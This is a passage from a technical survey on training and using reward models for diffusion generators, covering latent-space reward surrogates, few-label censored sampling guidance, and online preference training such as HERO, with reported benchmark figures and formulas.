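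DOLLAR's surrogates are much smaller than the image scorers they imitate, PickScore and HPSv2, which have about 632 million parameters each. The image-only surrogate has 189,441 parameters and consists of three convolutions, an average over positions and a final linear layer. The version that also takes the prompt as input has 763,009. Training minimises the squared difference between the surrogate's score for a latent and the image scorer's score for the decoded frames. Computing a gradient through the larger surrogate takes 26 MB of memory, compared with more than 90 GB for the image scorers.

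The surrogate comes close to its target within 2,000–3,000 iterations. Each of the eight GPUs handles one real and one generated clip per iteration, for a total of roughly 32,000–48,000 scored clips, which would take a person 95 to 140 hours to watch.

Ding and colleagues combined this reward with distillation, which trains a fast generator to match a slow one. On VBench, a benchmark of 16 automatic measures of video quality, the slow generator scored 80.25. The fast generator scored 80.65 with distillation alone and 82.57 with the HPSv2 surrogate added. Human judges, however, preferred the fast generator to the slow one only 51.1% of the time, excluding ties. Though this is close to parity, the fast generator is still useful because it samples 15.6 times faster.

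When the surrogate copied PickScore, the fast generator scored 82.37 on VBench, but people preferred the slow one overall, and also for its motion and its match with the prompt. Ding and colleagues suggest that people are quick to reject distorted shapes and unnatural movement, to which VBench is less sensitive. The choice of scorer to copy matters a good deal, since the surrogate is equally small in both cases and its size therefore does not explain the difference.

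### Scoring an unfinished image

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* adapts Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL into preference models that score noisy latents, called Latent Reward Models. The approach relies on the fact that diffusion models are already trained to process noisy latents.

Training starts with a pair of images from Pick-a-Pic, one of which a user preferred. The generator's encoder turns both into latents, and the researchers add the same randomly chosen amount of noise to each. Each noisy latent goes into the generator's main network, a UNet, together with the prompt and the noise level. A UNet shrinks the latent through a series of blocks to a coarse middle block, then expands it again. The scorer uses only the shrinking half and the middle block. It averages each block's features over all positions in the image, which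 leaves one list of numbers per block.

These features turned out to depend too little on the prompt. The researchers therefore run the UNet a second time with an empty prompt and exaggerate the difference in the middle block:

V_enhanced = V + 6.5 · (V − V_empty)

A trained layer combines the features from the generator's blocks into one image vector. The generator's text encoder supplies a vector of the same length for the prompt. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, each scaled to length one, times a constant. This is PickScore's design with a diffusion model's features in place of CLIP's. The loss is Bradley-Terry.

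The exaggeration brought a modest gain. A generator tuned with the scorer reached 48.4 on GenEval, compared with 46.6 without it, but scored slightly lower on aesthetics.

On held-out Pick-a-Pic choices, the SDXL version predicted the user's preference 67.4% of the time from clean latents and 69.3% with a little noise added (level 200 on a scale of 1,000). The smaller version, built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, reached 65.5% and 67.2%. PickScore, working from the images, reached 71.9%. Oddly, adding noise helped both versions. The researchers suggest that slight noise makes better use of the network's ability to extract features and helps it generalise.

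To tune a generator, the method draws four next latents from the same current one and scores them. If the best and worst scores differ enough, it trains the generator to make the best latent more probable and the worst less probable, which amounts to DPO applied one step at a time. The method uses the scores only to choose these pairs, so no gradient passes from the scorer to the generator. Training the scorer and tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 23 A100 GPU hours, compared with 80 for a similar method that scores decoded estimates and 240 for ordinary DPO. For SDXL, the figures were 92, 234 and 2,560 hours.

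The best argument for scoring noisy latents comes from a test that tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on different ranges of steps. Tuning only on the noisiest steps, from 750 to 950, gave a GenEval score of 48.3, almost the same as tuning on all steps. Tuning only on the last steps, from 200 to 0, gave 40.1, below the untuned generator's 42.6. By then the number of roses in an image is fixed, and only the texture of the petals can still change. The method that scores decoded estimates skips the steps above 750 because its scores are unreliable there, so it misses the steps where scores have the most effect.

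A latent scorer depends closely on its latent space. The scorer built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same encoder, from 48.6 to 56.0, but it lowered the score of SDXL, which has a different encoder, from 49.4 to 40.9.

### Trusting labels less as noise grows

The Latent Reward Model treats a label as equally informative at every noise level, even though heavy noise can hide the detail that decided the user's choice. Liu and colleagues' DiNa-LRM addresses this with the Thurstone model, which has an explicit parameter for the rater's error. They let the error variance grow with the noise in the latent:

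σ_u²(t) = 2 · σ²(t) + 0.01

Here σ(t) is the share of noise in the latent, from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. The constant 0.01 represents people's inconsistency in judging finished images.

Suppose two roses differ by 0.5 in score. For clean latents, the formula gives a 99.98% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The chance falls to 73% at a noise level of 0.4 and to 62% at 0.8. During training, when two scores are equal, a label pushes them apart about one-eleventh as strongly at noise level 0.8 as on clean latents.

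DiNa-LRM also replaces the usual logarithmic loss with 1 − √P, where P is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This loss never exceeds 1. Under Bradley-Terry, the most surprising labels influence training most, but with this loss a label's influence shrinks when it contradicts a confident prediction, which limits the damage from misclicks.

The scorer takes features from several layers of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer with about 2 billion parameters. It adjusts them for the noise level and passes them to a small head, which uses trainable vectors to gather the relevant features and turn them into a score. Liu and colleagues trained the scorer on about 800,000 comparisons from the dataset behind HPSv3.

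On four benchmarks of human choices, DiNa-LRM at a noise level of 0.4 agreed with people 71.5% of the time on average. Combining features from three noise levels (0.2, 0.5 and 0.7) raised this to 72.5%. HPSv3, which uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 74.8%. In one fine-tuning set-up, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71% less computation for the reward.

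The Latent Reward Models averaged under 62% accuracy in the same comparison, though the SDXL version had reached 69% on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset it was trained on. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test set.

Training on noisy latents also helped the scorer generalize to another dataset. When Liu and colleagues trained only on clean latents, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset was 74.4%, close to the full method's 75.0%. On a different dataset, HPDv2, accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 82.1% for the full method. Training on all noise levels closed most of that gap, reaching 78.7% even with a fixed error variance. A plausible reason is that noise hides fine textures peculiar to one dataset, so the scorer can't rely on them.

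### Reading a generator without changing it

The Latent Reward Model retrains its borrowed UNet, and DiNa-LRM lightly adapts its transformer, so scoring latents during generation with either model requires keeping a second large network in memory. Feng and colleagues' Latent Reward Registers leave the generator unchanged and read its internal activations during generation.

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and represents each as a token, a list of numbers that successive blocks update. In each block, attention updates every token using a weighted average of the other tokens' "values", with weights that depend on how well its "query" matches their "keys". Feng and colleagues add 32 trainable tokens, called registers. The registers attend to the image and text tokens, but those tokens don't attend to the registers, so adding them doesn't change what the generator computes.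 In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the registers pass through the first 12 blocks. A small network then combines them with averaged features from three of these blocks to produce a score.

The trainable parts have 147.6 million parameters in total, which is small compared with the generator but nearly 200 times as many as DOLLAR's larger surrogate.

Feng and colleagues tested at a noise level of 0.8, where an image is barely recognisable. Their best version agreed with people on 68.3% of 54,170 pairs from four benchmarks. DiNa-LRM reached 66.5%, and the two Latent Reward Models reached 58.0% and 56.4%. Noise this high is the hardest part of the range for DiNa-LRM, which does best between 0.3 and 0.7, but it is also where guidance has most of its effect.

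The method guides sampling by adding a push to each ordinary denoising step, in the direction that raises the score. The push is 30% as large as the step at high noise, 5% in the middle and zero near the end. This raised the average HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70. Pushes of the same size in the direction of ordinary prompt guidance gave 8.50, so the gain came from the learned direction.

Guidance raised peak memory only from 16.9 to 17.6 GiB, and the time per image from 3.0 to 5.4 seconds. Decoding at every step and scoring with ImageReward took 12.3 seconds. Guiding only the first 18 of 42 steps took 4.0 seconds and kept about 80% of the gain. When the registers instead supplied training targets, the generator reached the HPSv3 score of a policy-gradient method with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours.

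### When the ranking depends on the timestep

All these methods apply the finished image's label to its noisy versions. Xian, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that if we judge a whole generation by its score at one step, the ranking of two candidates can depend on which step we pick.

The blue roses show how this could happen. Suppose candidate a will become a single rose with smudged petals, and candidate b two roses with perfect petals. At high noise only the layout is visible, and a should rank higher. Near the end the petals become visible, and a scorer that gives weight to detail may rank b higher. Both rankings are reasonable forecasts from what is visible at the time. A ranking can also flip because the scorer is unreliable at one of the steps, and a single score is not enough to tell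 which has happened.

Xian and colleagues score each candidate at several timesteps and use disagreements across timesteps to avoid training on the wrong winner. Their scorer adds trainable tokens to the complete diffusion model and also uses the model's denoising output to compute the preference score.

DiNa-LRM uses a related remedy, combining three noise levels, but this did not always help in Liu and colleagues' tests. It raised accuracy by a point when the error variance grew with noise, and lowered it slightly, from 70.7% to 70.4%, when the variance was fixed, so more timesteps help only if the scorer has learned something useful at each.

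### A small readout does not mean few labels

These systems save computation and memory, but each learned from a large dataset or from a model trained on one. They are therefore not evidence that a few hundred labels are enough to train a scorer, even one that has only a few hundred thousand parameters and uses existing latent codes.

| Scorer | Reads | Trained parts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
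| LaSRO | Clean latent | Half a UNet and a head | ImageReward's rankings of generated images |
| DOLLAR | Clean latent | A network of up to 763,009 parameters | Scores from PickScore or HPSv2 |
| Latent Reward Model | Noisy latent | UNet and text encoder | 168,539 human choices |
| DiNa-LRM | Noisy latent | A head and a light adaptation of the transformer | About 800,000 human comparisons |
| Latent Reward Registers | Noisy latent | 147.6 million parameters beside a frozen transformer | HPSv3 and ImageReward rankings of about 123,000 images |

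Three of the five approximate other reward models, which themselves approximate human judgement. LaSRO's network approximates ImageReward, which was trained on 136,892 human comparisons. The registers learn to preserve the rankings of HPSv3 and ImageReward. On 800 images, the rank correlation between the registers' scores and those of the original models was between 0.76 and 0.83, where 1 would mean identical order.

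How much does the second step cost? Suppose the image scorer agrees with people on a share a of pairs, and the latent surrogate agrees with the image scorer on a share b. If the two kinds of error are independent, the surrogate agrees with people whenever both links hold or both fail:

agreement = a·b + (1 − a)·(1 − b)

With a = 75% and b = 90%, the result is 70%. The registers trained on HPSv3 follow this pattern. HPSv3 matches human preferences on 74.8% of pairs of clean images, and its registers match them on 67.9% at a noise level of 0.8.

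The registers trained on ImageReward don't fit the formula. They score 66.2% and ImageReward itself scores 65.3%, although the registers' inputs are much noisier. Under the formula, a copy can't score higher than its original, so the errors are not independent here. When the two disagree, the registers are right slightly more often. A copy can evidently leave out some of the original's quirks while keeping its general tendencies.

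A latent-space copy of a preference model adds no information about what a particular person wants. Fine-tuning against PickScore did not help Hiranaka and colleagues' rater get images of mountains seen from a train window. A perfect latent-space copy of PickScore would run faster but fail in the same way.

### Can pretrained features reduce the number of labels?

There is still a good argument for using the generator's latent space. A network trained from scratch has to learn from the same 512 labels what a rose looks like, how to count roses, and that this rater wants exactly one. If the generator's features already distinguish one rose from two, the network only has to learn the rater's preference.

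The evidence that such features carry information about preferences is fairly strong. When Liu and colleagues froze the whole transformer and trained only the head, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.3%. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a version without the registers, which used averaged features from the frozen generator, reached 64.3% at a noise level of 0.8, most of the way from chance to the full method's 68.3%. However, both heads learned from very large training sets, so these results show that the features contain the signal but not whether a few hundred labels are enough to find it.

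That is hard because a linear scorer has far more weights than there are labels. For a 512 × 512 image, the clean latent of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 in all, and the scorer has one weight for each. With 512 labels, some choice of weights will almost certainly fit them perfectly, even if the rater chose each label by tossing a coin.

Such a scorer would also be unsuitable because it can reward blue at a particular position but can't reward a rose wherever it appears. Averaging the UNet's middle-block activations over positions helps with both problems, because a feature that responds to roses then counts wherever the rose is, and only 1,280 numbers remain. This is still more than 512, so one would need to compress further or penalise large weights. Averaging can also give the same result for one large rose and two small ones.

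By this standard, DOLLAR's surrogate is very large for one person's 512 labels, although its 189,441 parameters are few for a GPU. Systems that learn from little data compress much more. Bai and colleagues fitted 50 weights per person, and LENS used codes of 16 numbers.

LaSRO suggests another way to reduce the number of labels needed: starting from a scorer already trained to judge general quality. Jia and colleagues trained their first surrogate on ImageReward for 30,000 steps. They then needed only 2,000 more steps to adapt it to the score for correct attributes, and 10,000 to adapt it to a score for agreement with the prompt. The labels were still machine-generated, at several images per step, but a personal preference model could similarly start from a general one.

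There is little direct evidence on the effect of the number of labels. In the Latent Reward Model's filtering test, cutting 511,840 pairs to 168,539 improved the tuned generator. But the filter also changed the mix of pairs, so the test is better evidence about label quality than quantity. A cleaner experiment would train the same scorer on random subsets of different sizes.

Tao and colleagues' work on language models comes closer, since they trained a small network on fixed embeddings. When they trained it without synthetic data, the answers it selected earned an average grade of 0.68 with 100 training pairs and 1.43 with 1,000. So even with pretrained features, ten times as many labels made a large difference.

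### Distance in latent space is not perceived difference

Many methods for small datasets assume that similar inputs have similar scores. For instance, a Gaussian process over latent codes predicts the score of a new output from the labelled outputs near it. This works only if outputs that are close in latent space also look alike to the rater, which is doubtful for several reasons.

The first is that ordinary distance counts every number in the latent equally. Suppose a second rose appears in an 8 × 8 patch of the grid and changes each of the 256 numbers there by 1. The latent moves by √256 = 16. Shifting all 16,384 numbers by 0.125 moves it the same distance. That shift might change the tint too slightly for the rater to notice, whereas the second rose turns a good image into a bad one.

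Distance is even less informative for the initial noise. Two random blocks of 16,384 Gaussian numbers lie about 181 apart, and this distance typically varies by only about 1. Almost all starting points are equally far apart, so a new one has no near neighbours among those the rater has judged.

The effect of a given latent distance also changes during generation. Jia and colleagues shifted noisy latents by a small fixed proportion, let a two-step generator finish each image, and measured how much the score changed relative to the size of the shift. They repeated this for 1,000 combinations of prompt and starting noise at each of five noise levels. Both ImageReward and a measure of general image quality became more sensitive as the noise level rose, so a shift that hardly matters near the end of generation can produce a different picture near the beginning. These were automatic scores, so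 the experiment doesn't measure what people would notice, but it does rule out converting latent distance to quality at one fixed rate throughout generation.

A trained scorer can avoid the problem by learning which directions matter and ignoring the rest. With few labels, it has to learn these directions from the rater's own judgements. HERO does this by training an embedding in which the images the rater called good lie close together.

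## Can a few minutes of labels steer a generator without retraining it?

A few minutes of labels can be enough if the generator already makes acceptable outputs fairly often and the rater only wants to remove the rest. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) shows this for diffusion models. The method leaves the generator's weights unchanged, trains a small reward model on good/bad labels, and uses the reward model's gradient to guide sampling. In one test, about three minutes of labelling cut the share of generated church photographs with a stock-photo watermark from 11.4% to 0.76%.

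### The distribution to aim for

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x, and r(x) the probability that the rater would label it good. Yoon and colleagues try to sample from

p_new(x) ∝ p(x) · r(x)

where ∝ means "proportional to". An image that the rater would certainly reject gets probability zero. Two images that the rater would accept equally often keep the same odds relative to each other, so in theory the churches without watermarks stay as varied as before.

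In practice r is an estimate, and its errors matter more when bad images are common. Suppose the reward model scores every bad image 0.1 and every good one 0.9. If 11.9% of the generator's images are bad, the formula leaves 1.5% bad, but if 68.6% are bad, it leaves 19.5%.

### From the reward to the denoising step

A diffusion sampler moves each noisy latent in the direction that makes it more probable, using the gradient of the log-probability. Taking logarithms turns the product p · r into a sum, so the reward model simply adds a term. At each step, the sampler replaces the network's guess at the noise, ε̂, with

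ε̂_new = ε̂ − ω · σ_t · ∇ log r_t(z_t)

Here r_t(z_t) is the probability that the finished image will be good, given the noisy latent z_t, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1 and an accurate r_t, the samples approximately follow the target distribution. Yoon and colleagues used values of ω from 1 to 5. Values above 1 filter more strongly but have weaker theoretical support.

If the reward model r is a logistic function of some score s, then ∇ log r = (1 − r) · ∇s. A latent with r = 0.05 gets 95% of ∇s and one with r = 0.99 gets 1%, so with the logarithm, guidance changes very little in images that are already on course to be good.

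For two of their five tasks, the researchers trained r_t from scratch on labelled images with noise added. For the other three, they started from ResNet18, a small classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. ResNet18 takes clean images as input, so they applied it to the predicted clean image, computed from ẑ_0 as in the previous section, and passed the gradient back through the generator's network.

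This shortcut loses the guarantee because the correct r_t is the average reward of all the images that could still result, and the shortcut instead computes the reward of their average. If half the possible church images have a watermark, the average image has a faint one, and a classifier trained on clear watermarks might score it either way.

Two additions strengthen the filter. Backward guidance takes five gradient steps directly on the predicted clean image, then computes the noise prediction that would have produced the adjusted image. Recurrence adds noise back after a denoising step and repeats the step, so that each step runs four times in total. A 50-step Stable Diffusion run therefore takes 200 passes instead of 50.

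### What the labels achieved

| Unwanted images | Bad examples used | Rater's time | Bad before | Bad after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Churches with a watermark | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Tench (a fish) with a human face in the picture | 30 | At most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| "A photo of a human" with unwanted text | 100 | At most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |
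| Broken bedrooms | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |

The text task used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the others used generators trained on narrower sets of images. The rater has to look at many more images than just the bad examples in the table. The totals were about 100 labels for the sevens, 600 for the text and 900 for the bedrooms.

### Five models when bad images are rare

When most images are good, the rater soon has plenty of good examples and very few bad ones. Yoon and colleagues then train five reward models. Each learns from all the bad images and an equal number of good ones, drawn at random with replacement. The final reward is the product of the five:

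r(x) = r_1(x) · r_2(x) · r_3(x) · r_4(x) · r_5(x)

If four models give an image 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.1, the product is 0.08, so one low score is enough to make the product low. The training loss also weights mistakes on bad images 10 to 50 times as heavily as mistakes on good ones.

The researchers compared this ensemble with one of its five members and with a single model trained on all the labels. The table shows the share of bad images that remained when sampling used neither backward guidance nor recurrence.

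| Task | One model, balanced subset | One model, all labels | Product of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 1.30% | 0.98% | 0.60% |
| Watermarks | 3.02% | 3.84% | 1.36% |
| Unwanted text | 7.10% | 7.95% | 3.86% |
| Broken bedrooms | 8.68% | 8.48% | 4.56% |

For watermarks and unwanted text, the model trained on all the labels did worse than the one trained on a balanced subset, despite having about five times as many good images. It did slightly better on the other two tasks. Training a single model on more good images therefore brought no reliable benefit, but spreading the same labels over five models removed 39–65% of the remaining bad images.

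The researchers gave the single models five times the guidance weight, so stronger guidance alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble probably does better because adding the gradients of its five log-rewards reinforces what the models have in common and partly cancels the quirks each one learned from its own training sample.

### Repeated rounds when bad images are common

ImageNet's tench pictures mostly show anglers holding up their catch, so most generated tench images include a human face. For this task, the researchers used a single reward model and three rounds of labelling. In each round, the rater supplied ten images with a face and ten without, and the researchers retrained the reward model on all the images labelled so far. From the second round on, the images came from the generator guided by the latest reward model.

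The share of images with faces fell to 17.8%, then 7.5%, then 2.2%, and backward guidance and recurrence lowered it to 1.0%. Labelling the same number of images at the start worked less well, leaving 10.7% instead of 7.5% and 6.8% instead of 2.2%.

*Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (Oertell, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains why the rounds help. As with the Atari agents trained only on early comparisons, steering leads to outputs unlike those the first reward model learned from. Faces that model misses make up a growing share of the faces that remain, and labeling guided images gives it examples of them.

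SLCD repeats the cycle with a computed score in place of a rater. It guides the generator to a random step, lets it finish without guidance, and scores the result. This matches the definition of r_t, which concerns what the original generator would produce from a noisy latent. Yoon and colleagues instead add noise to finished images, which is less exact in later rounds but turns each human label into many training examples.

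Oertell and colleagues prove that the guided samples approach the target distribution over successive rounds if the model can represent the true rewards and its errors average out. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SLCD raised the median aesthetic score from 5.62 to 6.31, while generating several images without guidance and keeping the best gave 6.11. Generating an image took 6.06 seconds with SLCD and 5.99 without guidance. The labels came from an automatic scorer, which can rate as many images as needed, so these results do not show how many human labels the method would need.

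Repeated rounds suit common faults only. Once a filter has reduced the bad images to about 1%, finding ten more takes about 1,000 labels.

### Is guidance better than throwing images away?

The obvious alternative to guidance is to generate images normally and discard those with a low reward. With the first-round tench reward model, discarding images that scored below 0.5 left 32.0% bad images, and raising the threshold to 0.8 left 29.8%. Guidance with the same reward model produced 17.8% bad images.

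The lower threshold kept 28.2% of all images. Since 68.6% of images initially had faces, this implies the model rejected about 87% of the images with faces, but also about 39% of those without. Raising the threshold helped little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

Guidance compares less favorably with simply discarding bad images on the bedrooms. Discarding left 4.16% of images bad at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.30% at 0.8, while plain guidance with the ensemble left 4.56%. Guidance did better, at 1.36%, only with backward guidance and recurrence. At the higher threshold, the sampler has to generate about 1.8 images for each one it keeps, which takes less computation than repeating every denoising step four times. Discarding bad images is therefore a strong alternative when most images are good and a little delay is acceptable.

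### Why so few labels are enough

The reward model's task is easy because it only has to make a yes/no classification of images from one generator, often of one subject. In the easier tasks, the correct label depends on a single visible feature. The reward model doesn't have to rank two good images of a church, and the generator already provides the ability to draw one.

The labels were also unusually clean because the researchers labelled the images themselves, using clear criteria. Even for the broken bedrooms, they listed seven faults that counted, such as a distorted bed, and three oddities to ignore, such as garbled text. A rater with a vaguer goal would be less consistent and would need to label more images.

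Pretraining also mattered. When the team trained a bedroom reward model from scratch, it fitted its training images but recognised only 71% of new bad images and 43% of new good ones. With its guidance, 15.7% of generated images were bad, no better than the 12.6% without guidance. This model also took noisy images as input instead of predicted clean ones, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, the fifteen minutes of bedroom labels were used to train a model already pretrained on more than a million labelled ImageNet photographs.

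### What the percentages leave out

The share of bad images doesn't measure diversity, so a generator that produced the same perfect church every time would score 0%. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is harder to measure, and they judged it only by eye, from printed samples.

The reported figures give some reason for concern that filtering also removes good images. With the bedroom ensemble, a threshold of 0.5 kept 74.5% of images, although 87.4% of all the images were good. Allowing for the bad images that were kept, this threshold discarded about 18% of the good bedrooms, and a threshold of 0.8 discarded about 38%. Guidance steers the generator away from the same kinds of images. If the ensemble wrongly scores dark rooms as malformed, guidance will make dark rooms rarer, and a person looking through a page of attractive bedrooms might not notice.

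Guidance can also damage images in ways that the percentages don't measure. *ASCG* (2026) describes how strong guidance against nudity can destroy an image's structure, after which NudeNet, an automatic detector, classifies the result as safe because it contains no recognisable human features. To address this, *ASCG* adds images of people with simulated colour damage as a separate class when training the guiding classifier. The training set had 6,000 synthetic images, far more than a rater would label in three minutes. Human graders are less likely to mistake a damaged image for a good one, but the tench test defined a good image as any image without a face, so a badly distorted fish would still have counted as good.

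### Designs for machine parts

In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) applied the method to TopoDiff, a diffusion model that lays out material in a mechanical part so the part can carry given loads. TopoDiff already uses automatic predictors of stiffness and loose material, but some of its designs still contain detached pieces or fail to connect to a support.

Human experts marked these two faults on generated designs, typically labelling more than 20 designs in a session of under two minutes. Kim and colleagues trained one small classifier for each fault, often on fewer than 100 designs, and added both classifiers' gradients to the denoising steps. They used the loose-material classifier only in the later steps, because its predictions were unreliable under heavy noise. For a second round, the experts labelled guided designs, and the researchers averaged the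 old and new classifiers.

The test used 100 random combinations of loads and supports, with three designs for each. Faults at the supports fell from 48.3% of designs to 31.3% after the first round and 28.7% after the second. Loose material rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round, then fell to 4.7% after the second. With 300 designs per condition, the first drop in support faults is clear, but each second-round improvement was about eight designs and could be chance.

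This is a much weaker result than the removal of watermarks. A watermark looks much the same on every church, whereas a correct connection depends on where the supports are, which changes with every task. Averaging scores is also more lenient than multiplying them. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 but a product of 0.09. Kim and colleagues report no loss of diversity, but they didn't measure diversity.

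### Proteins, text and personal taste

In *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization*, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2025) guided frozen generators of protein sequences with predictors trained on 200 sequences labelled for fitness, which meant enzyme activity for one protein and fluorescence for another. As they strengthened the guidance, the generated sequences became fitter but less diverse.

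With the same labels, most of the guided diffusion models outperformed a language model fine-tuned with DPO. This suggests that guidance steers better than fine-tuning, but the comparison also changed the generator. In a test with repeated rounds, using ten predictors, each to guide some of the new sequences, produced a higher maximum fitness than using one. The labels and final grades came from a model fitted to thousands of laboratory measurements, so they did not contain the noise of human judgement.

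Yoon and colleagues knew of no similar result for language models. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has since steered frozen language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each candidate next word or word fragment, it adds a weighted reward from a small reward model to the probability the language model gives it, then picks the candidate with the highest total. After each pair of answers, GPT-4o, simulating a user, picks the better one, and the reward model learns from all the choices so far.

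Most of the gain came within the first 20 choices, and scores peaked at 40–60. A reward weight of 1 worked best. Weights of 2 and 5 lowered the scores, which Qu and colleagues attribute to less coherent text.

Some of the improvement in the noise test seems to come from something other than the user's choices. The automatic score was 0.451 with an untrained reward model and 0.656 with one trained on clean labels. It was still 0.610 with half the labels flipped, when they should carry no information, and 0.493 with 90% flipped. The small drop to 0.649 with 30% flipped is therefore weak evidence that the method copes well with noise.

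Personal taste is harder to capture than a watermark. Bai and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 with each user's 50 personal weights, and GPT-5.5 preferred the result to the unsteered image in 63.0% of comparisons. Adding a written profile of the user to the prompt gave 55.7%. GPT-5.5 had seen ten of the user's past choices, but the users did not rate the images. General quality scores barely changed, which suggests the gain reflected individual taste. For users with few choices, Bai and colleagues split the weights into a part shared by everyone and a penalised personal deviation. This added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy for users with 21–30 training pairs, but nothing for those with 11–20.

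### When the generator rarely produces what the rater wants

Guidance, like simple selection, is limited to outputs the generator can already produce, because the target p(x) · r(x) is zero wherever p(x) is zero. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) reports the same limit for robots, where steering a frozen controller produces only movements close to those it already proposes.

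In practice, good examples become too rare to label earlier than this. If one image in 10,000 is good, a perfect reward model could in principle guide the generator to it, but a rater would have to look through about 100,000 images to find ten good examples. Examples from outside the generator can sometimes help. Yoon and colleagues replaced the generated images of watermarked churches with 30 screenshots from a stock-photo site and still reduced watermarks to 1.4%. They did not test whether outside examples of good images would also work.

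In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced rare behaviour by retraining the generator, in this case a robot arm's controller. They wanted the arm to lift objects higher than it normally did. In each round, a user selected the best attempts out of 50, and they retrained the controller on them so that it would tend to lift higher in the next round. After three rounds and 150 labelled attempts, the maximum height had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 cm.

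## How are the preference model and the generator trained together while a person judges?

If good outputs are rare, the generator has to change, and the rater has to label new outputs as it does. Online training does this in a loop. The generator makes a batch of outputs and a rater judges them. The system then refits the preference model to the labels, uses the model's scores to update the generator, and repeats the process with a new batch.

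### Why the labels have to follow the generator

A policy-gradient update makes each output more or less probable in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus the average score for the same prompt. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use this to estimate how a small update changes the average quality of the outputs:

change in quality ≈ η · E[R(x) · A(x)]

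Here R(x) is the rater's opinion of output x, A(x) is its advantage according to the preference model, η is the step size, and E is the average over the current generator's outputs. The update helps if the preference model and the rater tend to agree about which of the current outputs are better, even if they disagree about outputs the generator no longer makes.

Each generator update that relies on the preference model makes that model slightly more out of date. Suppose a preference model for images of blue roses has learned mainly that the images should include a vase. Training the generator on its scores makes missing vases rare. Once nearly every image has a vase, the remaining differences in score are mostly errors, and further training fits the generator to those errors. New labels can teach the preference model that the most common fault is now a second rose, but the next updates will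 make that fault rare too.

Ye and Benton trained a language model to write short stories, using a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert. The reward model's agreement with the expert fell as training went on. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, each refit sharply raised its agreement, but within 200 training steps the expert's grades for the stories were falling again. A reward model that learned from the expert's full written critiques, with the same amount of data and refits every 800 steps, brought the stories up to the level reached by training on the expert's own scores. The damage was hard to reverse once training had gone too far, which is a reason to collect new labels before quality drops.

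In the language-model experiments in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), online training with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000.

### How HERO turns three kinds of label into a reward

HERO largely avoids the problem of an outdated preference model by training the generator only on images the rater has just judged. In each round, Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes 64 images from one prompt. The rater marks the good ones, and the rest count as bad. The rater then picks the best of the good ones, which takes another 3 to 5 seconds.

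HERO then trains a network on the clean latents of these images. The network turns each latent into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Three further layers, which HERO uses only for computing the loss, shorten the embedding to 512. The loss compares three images at a time: the best one, another good one and a bad one. It uses cosine similarity, S, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

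loss = max(S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5, 0)

The loss is zero when the good image's similarity to the best image exceeds the bad image's by at least 0.5. Hiranaka and colleagues print the two similarities in the opposite order, which would be correct for distances but, with similarities, would train the network to push good images away from the best one. This is presumably a misprint, since the method works.

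After this training, the reward for each image in the batch is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the best image's embedding:

reward(z) = E(z) · E(z_best) / (|E(z)| · |E(z_best)|)

To see how this works, suppose the embedding had only two numbers, and ignore the three extra layers. The best image is at (3, 4). A good image of a single blue rose is at (4, 3), a bad image of a purple rose at (5, 0), and a bad image of two roses at (4, −3). All four embeddings have length 5, so the rewards are:

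- best image: (3·3 + 4·4) / 25 = 1
- good image: (4·3 + 3·4) / 25 = 0.96
- purple rose: (5·3 + 0·4) / 25 = 0.6
- two roses: (4·3 − 3·4) / 25 = 0

The loss for the good image and the purple rose is 0.6 − 0.96 + 0.5 = 0.14, so training would move the purple rose further from the best image. The loss for the good image and the two roses is already zero.

The rater gave the purple rose and the two blue roses the same label, but they receive different rewards. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that such differences give the generator additional information. But the rater never said that a purple rose is better than two blue ones. That ranking comes from how similar the latents are, and it may not match what the rater thinks.

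### Updating the generator and choosing the next noise

HERO updates the generator with DDPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can go. It trains a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) instead of changing all of the generator's weights. It also computes the update from only about the last five denoising steps. In the test on hands, this cut the training time per round from about ten minutes to two and a half, which shortens the person's wait for the next batch.

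The next batch doesn't start from fresh noise. HERO saves the initial noise of every image the rater liked. It starts about half of the new images near the noise of the best image and the rest near the noise of the good ones:

new noise = liked noise + √0.1 · ε

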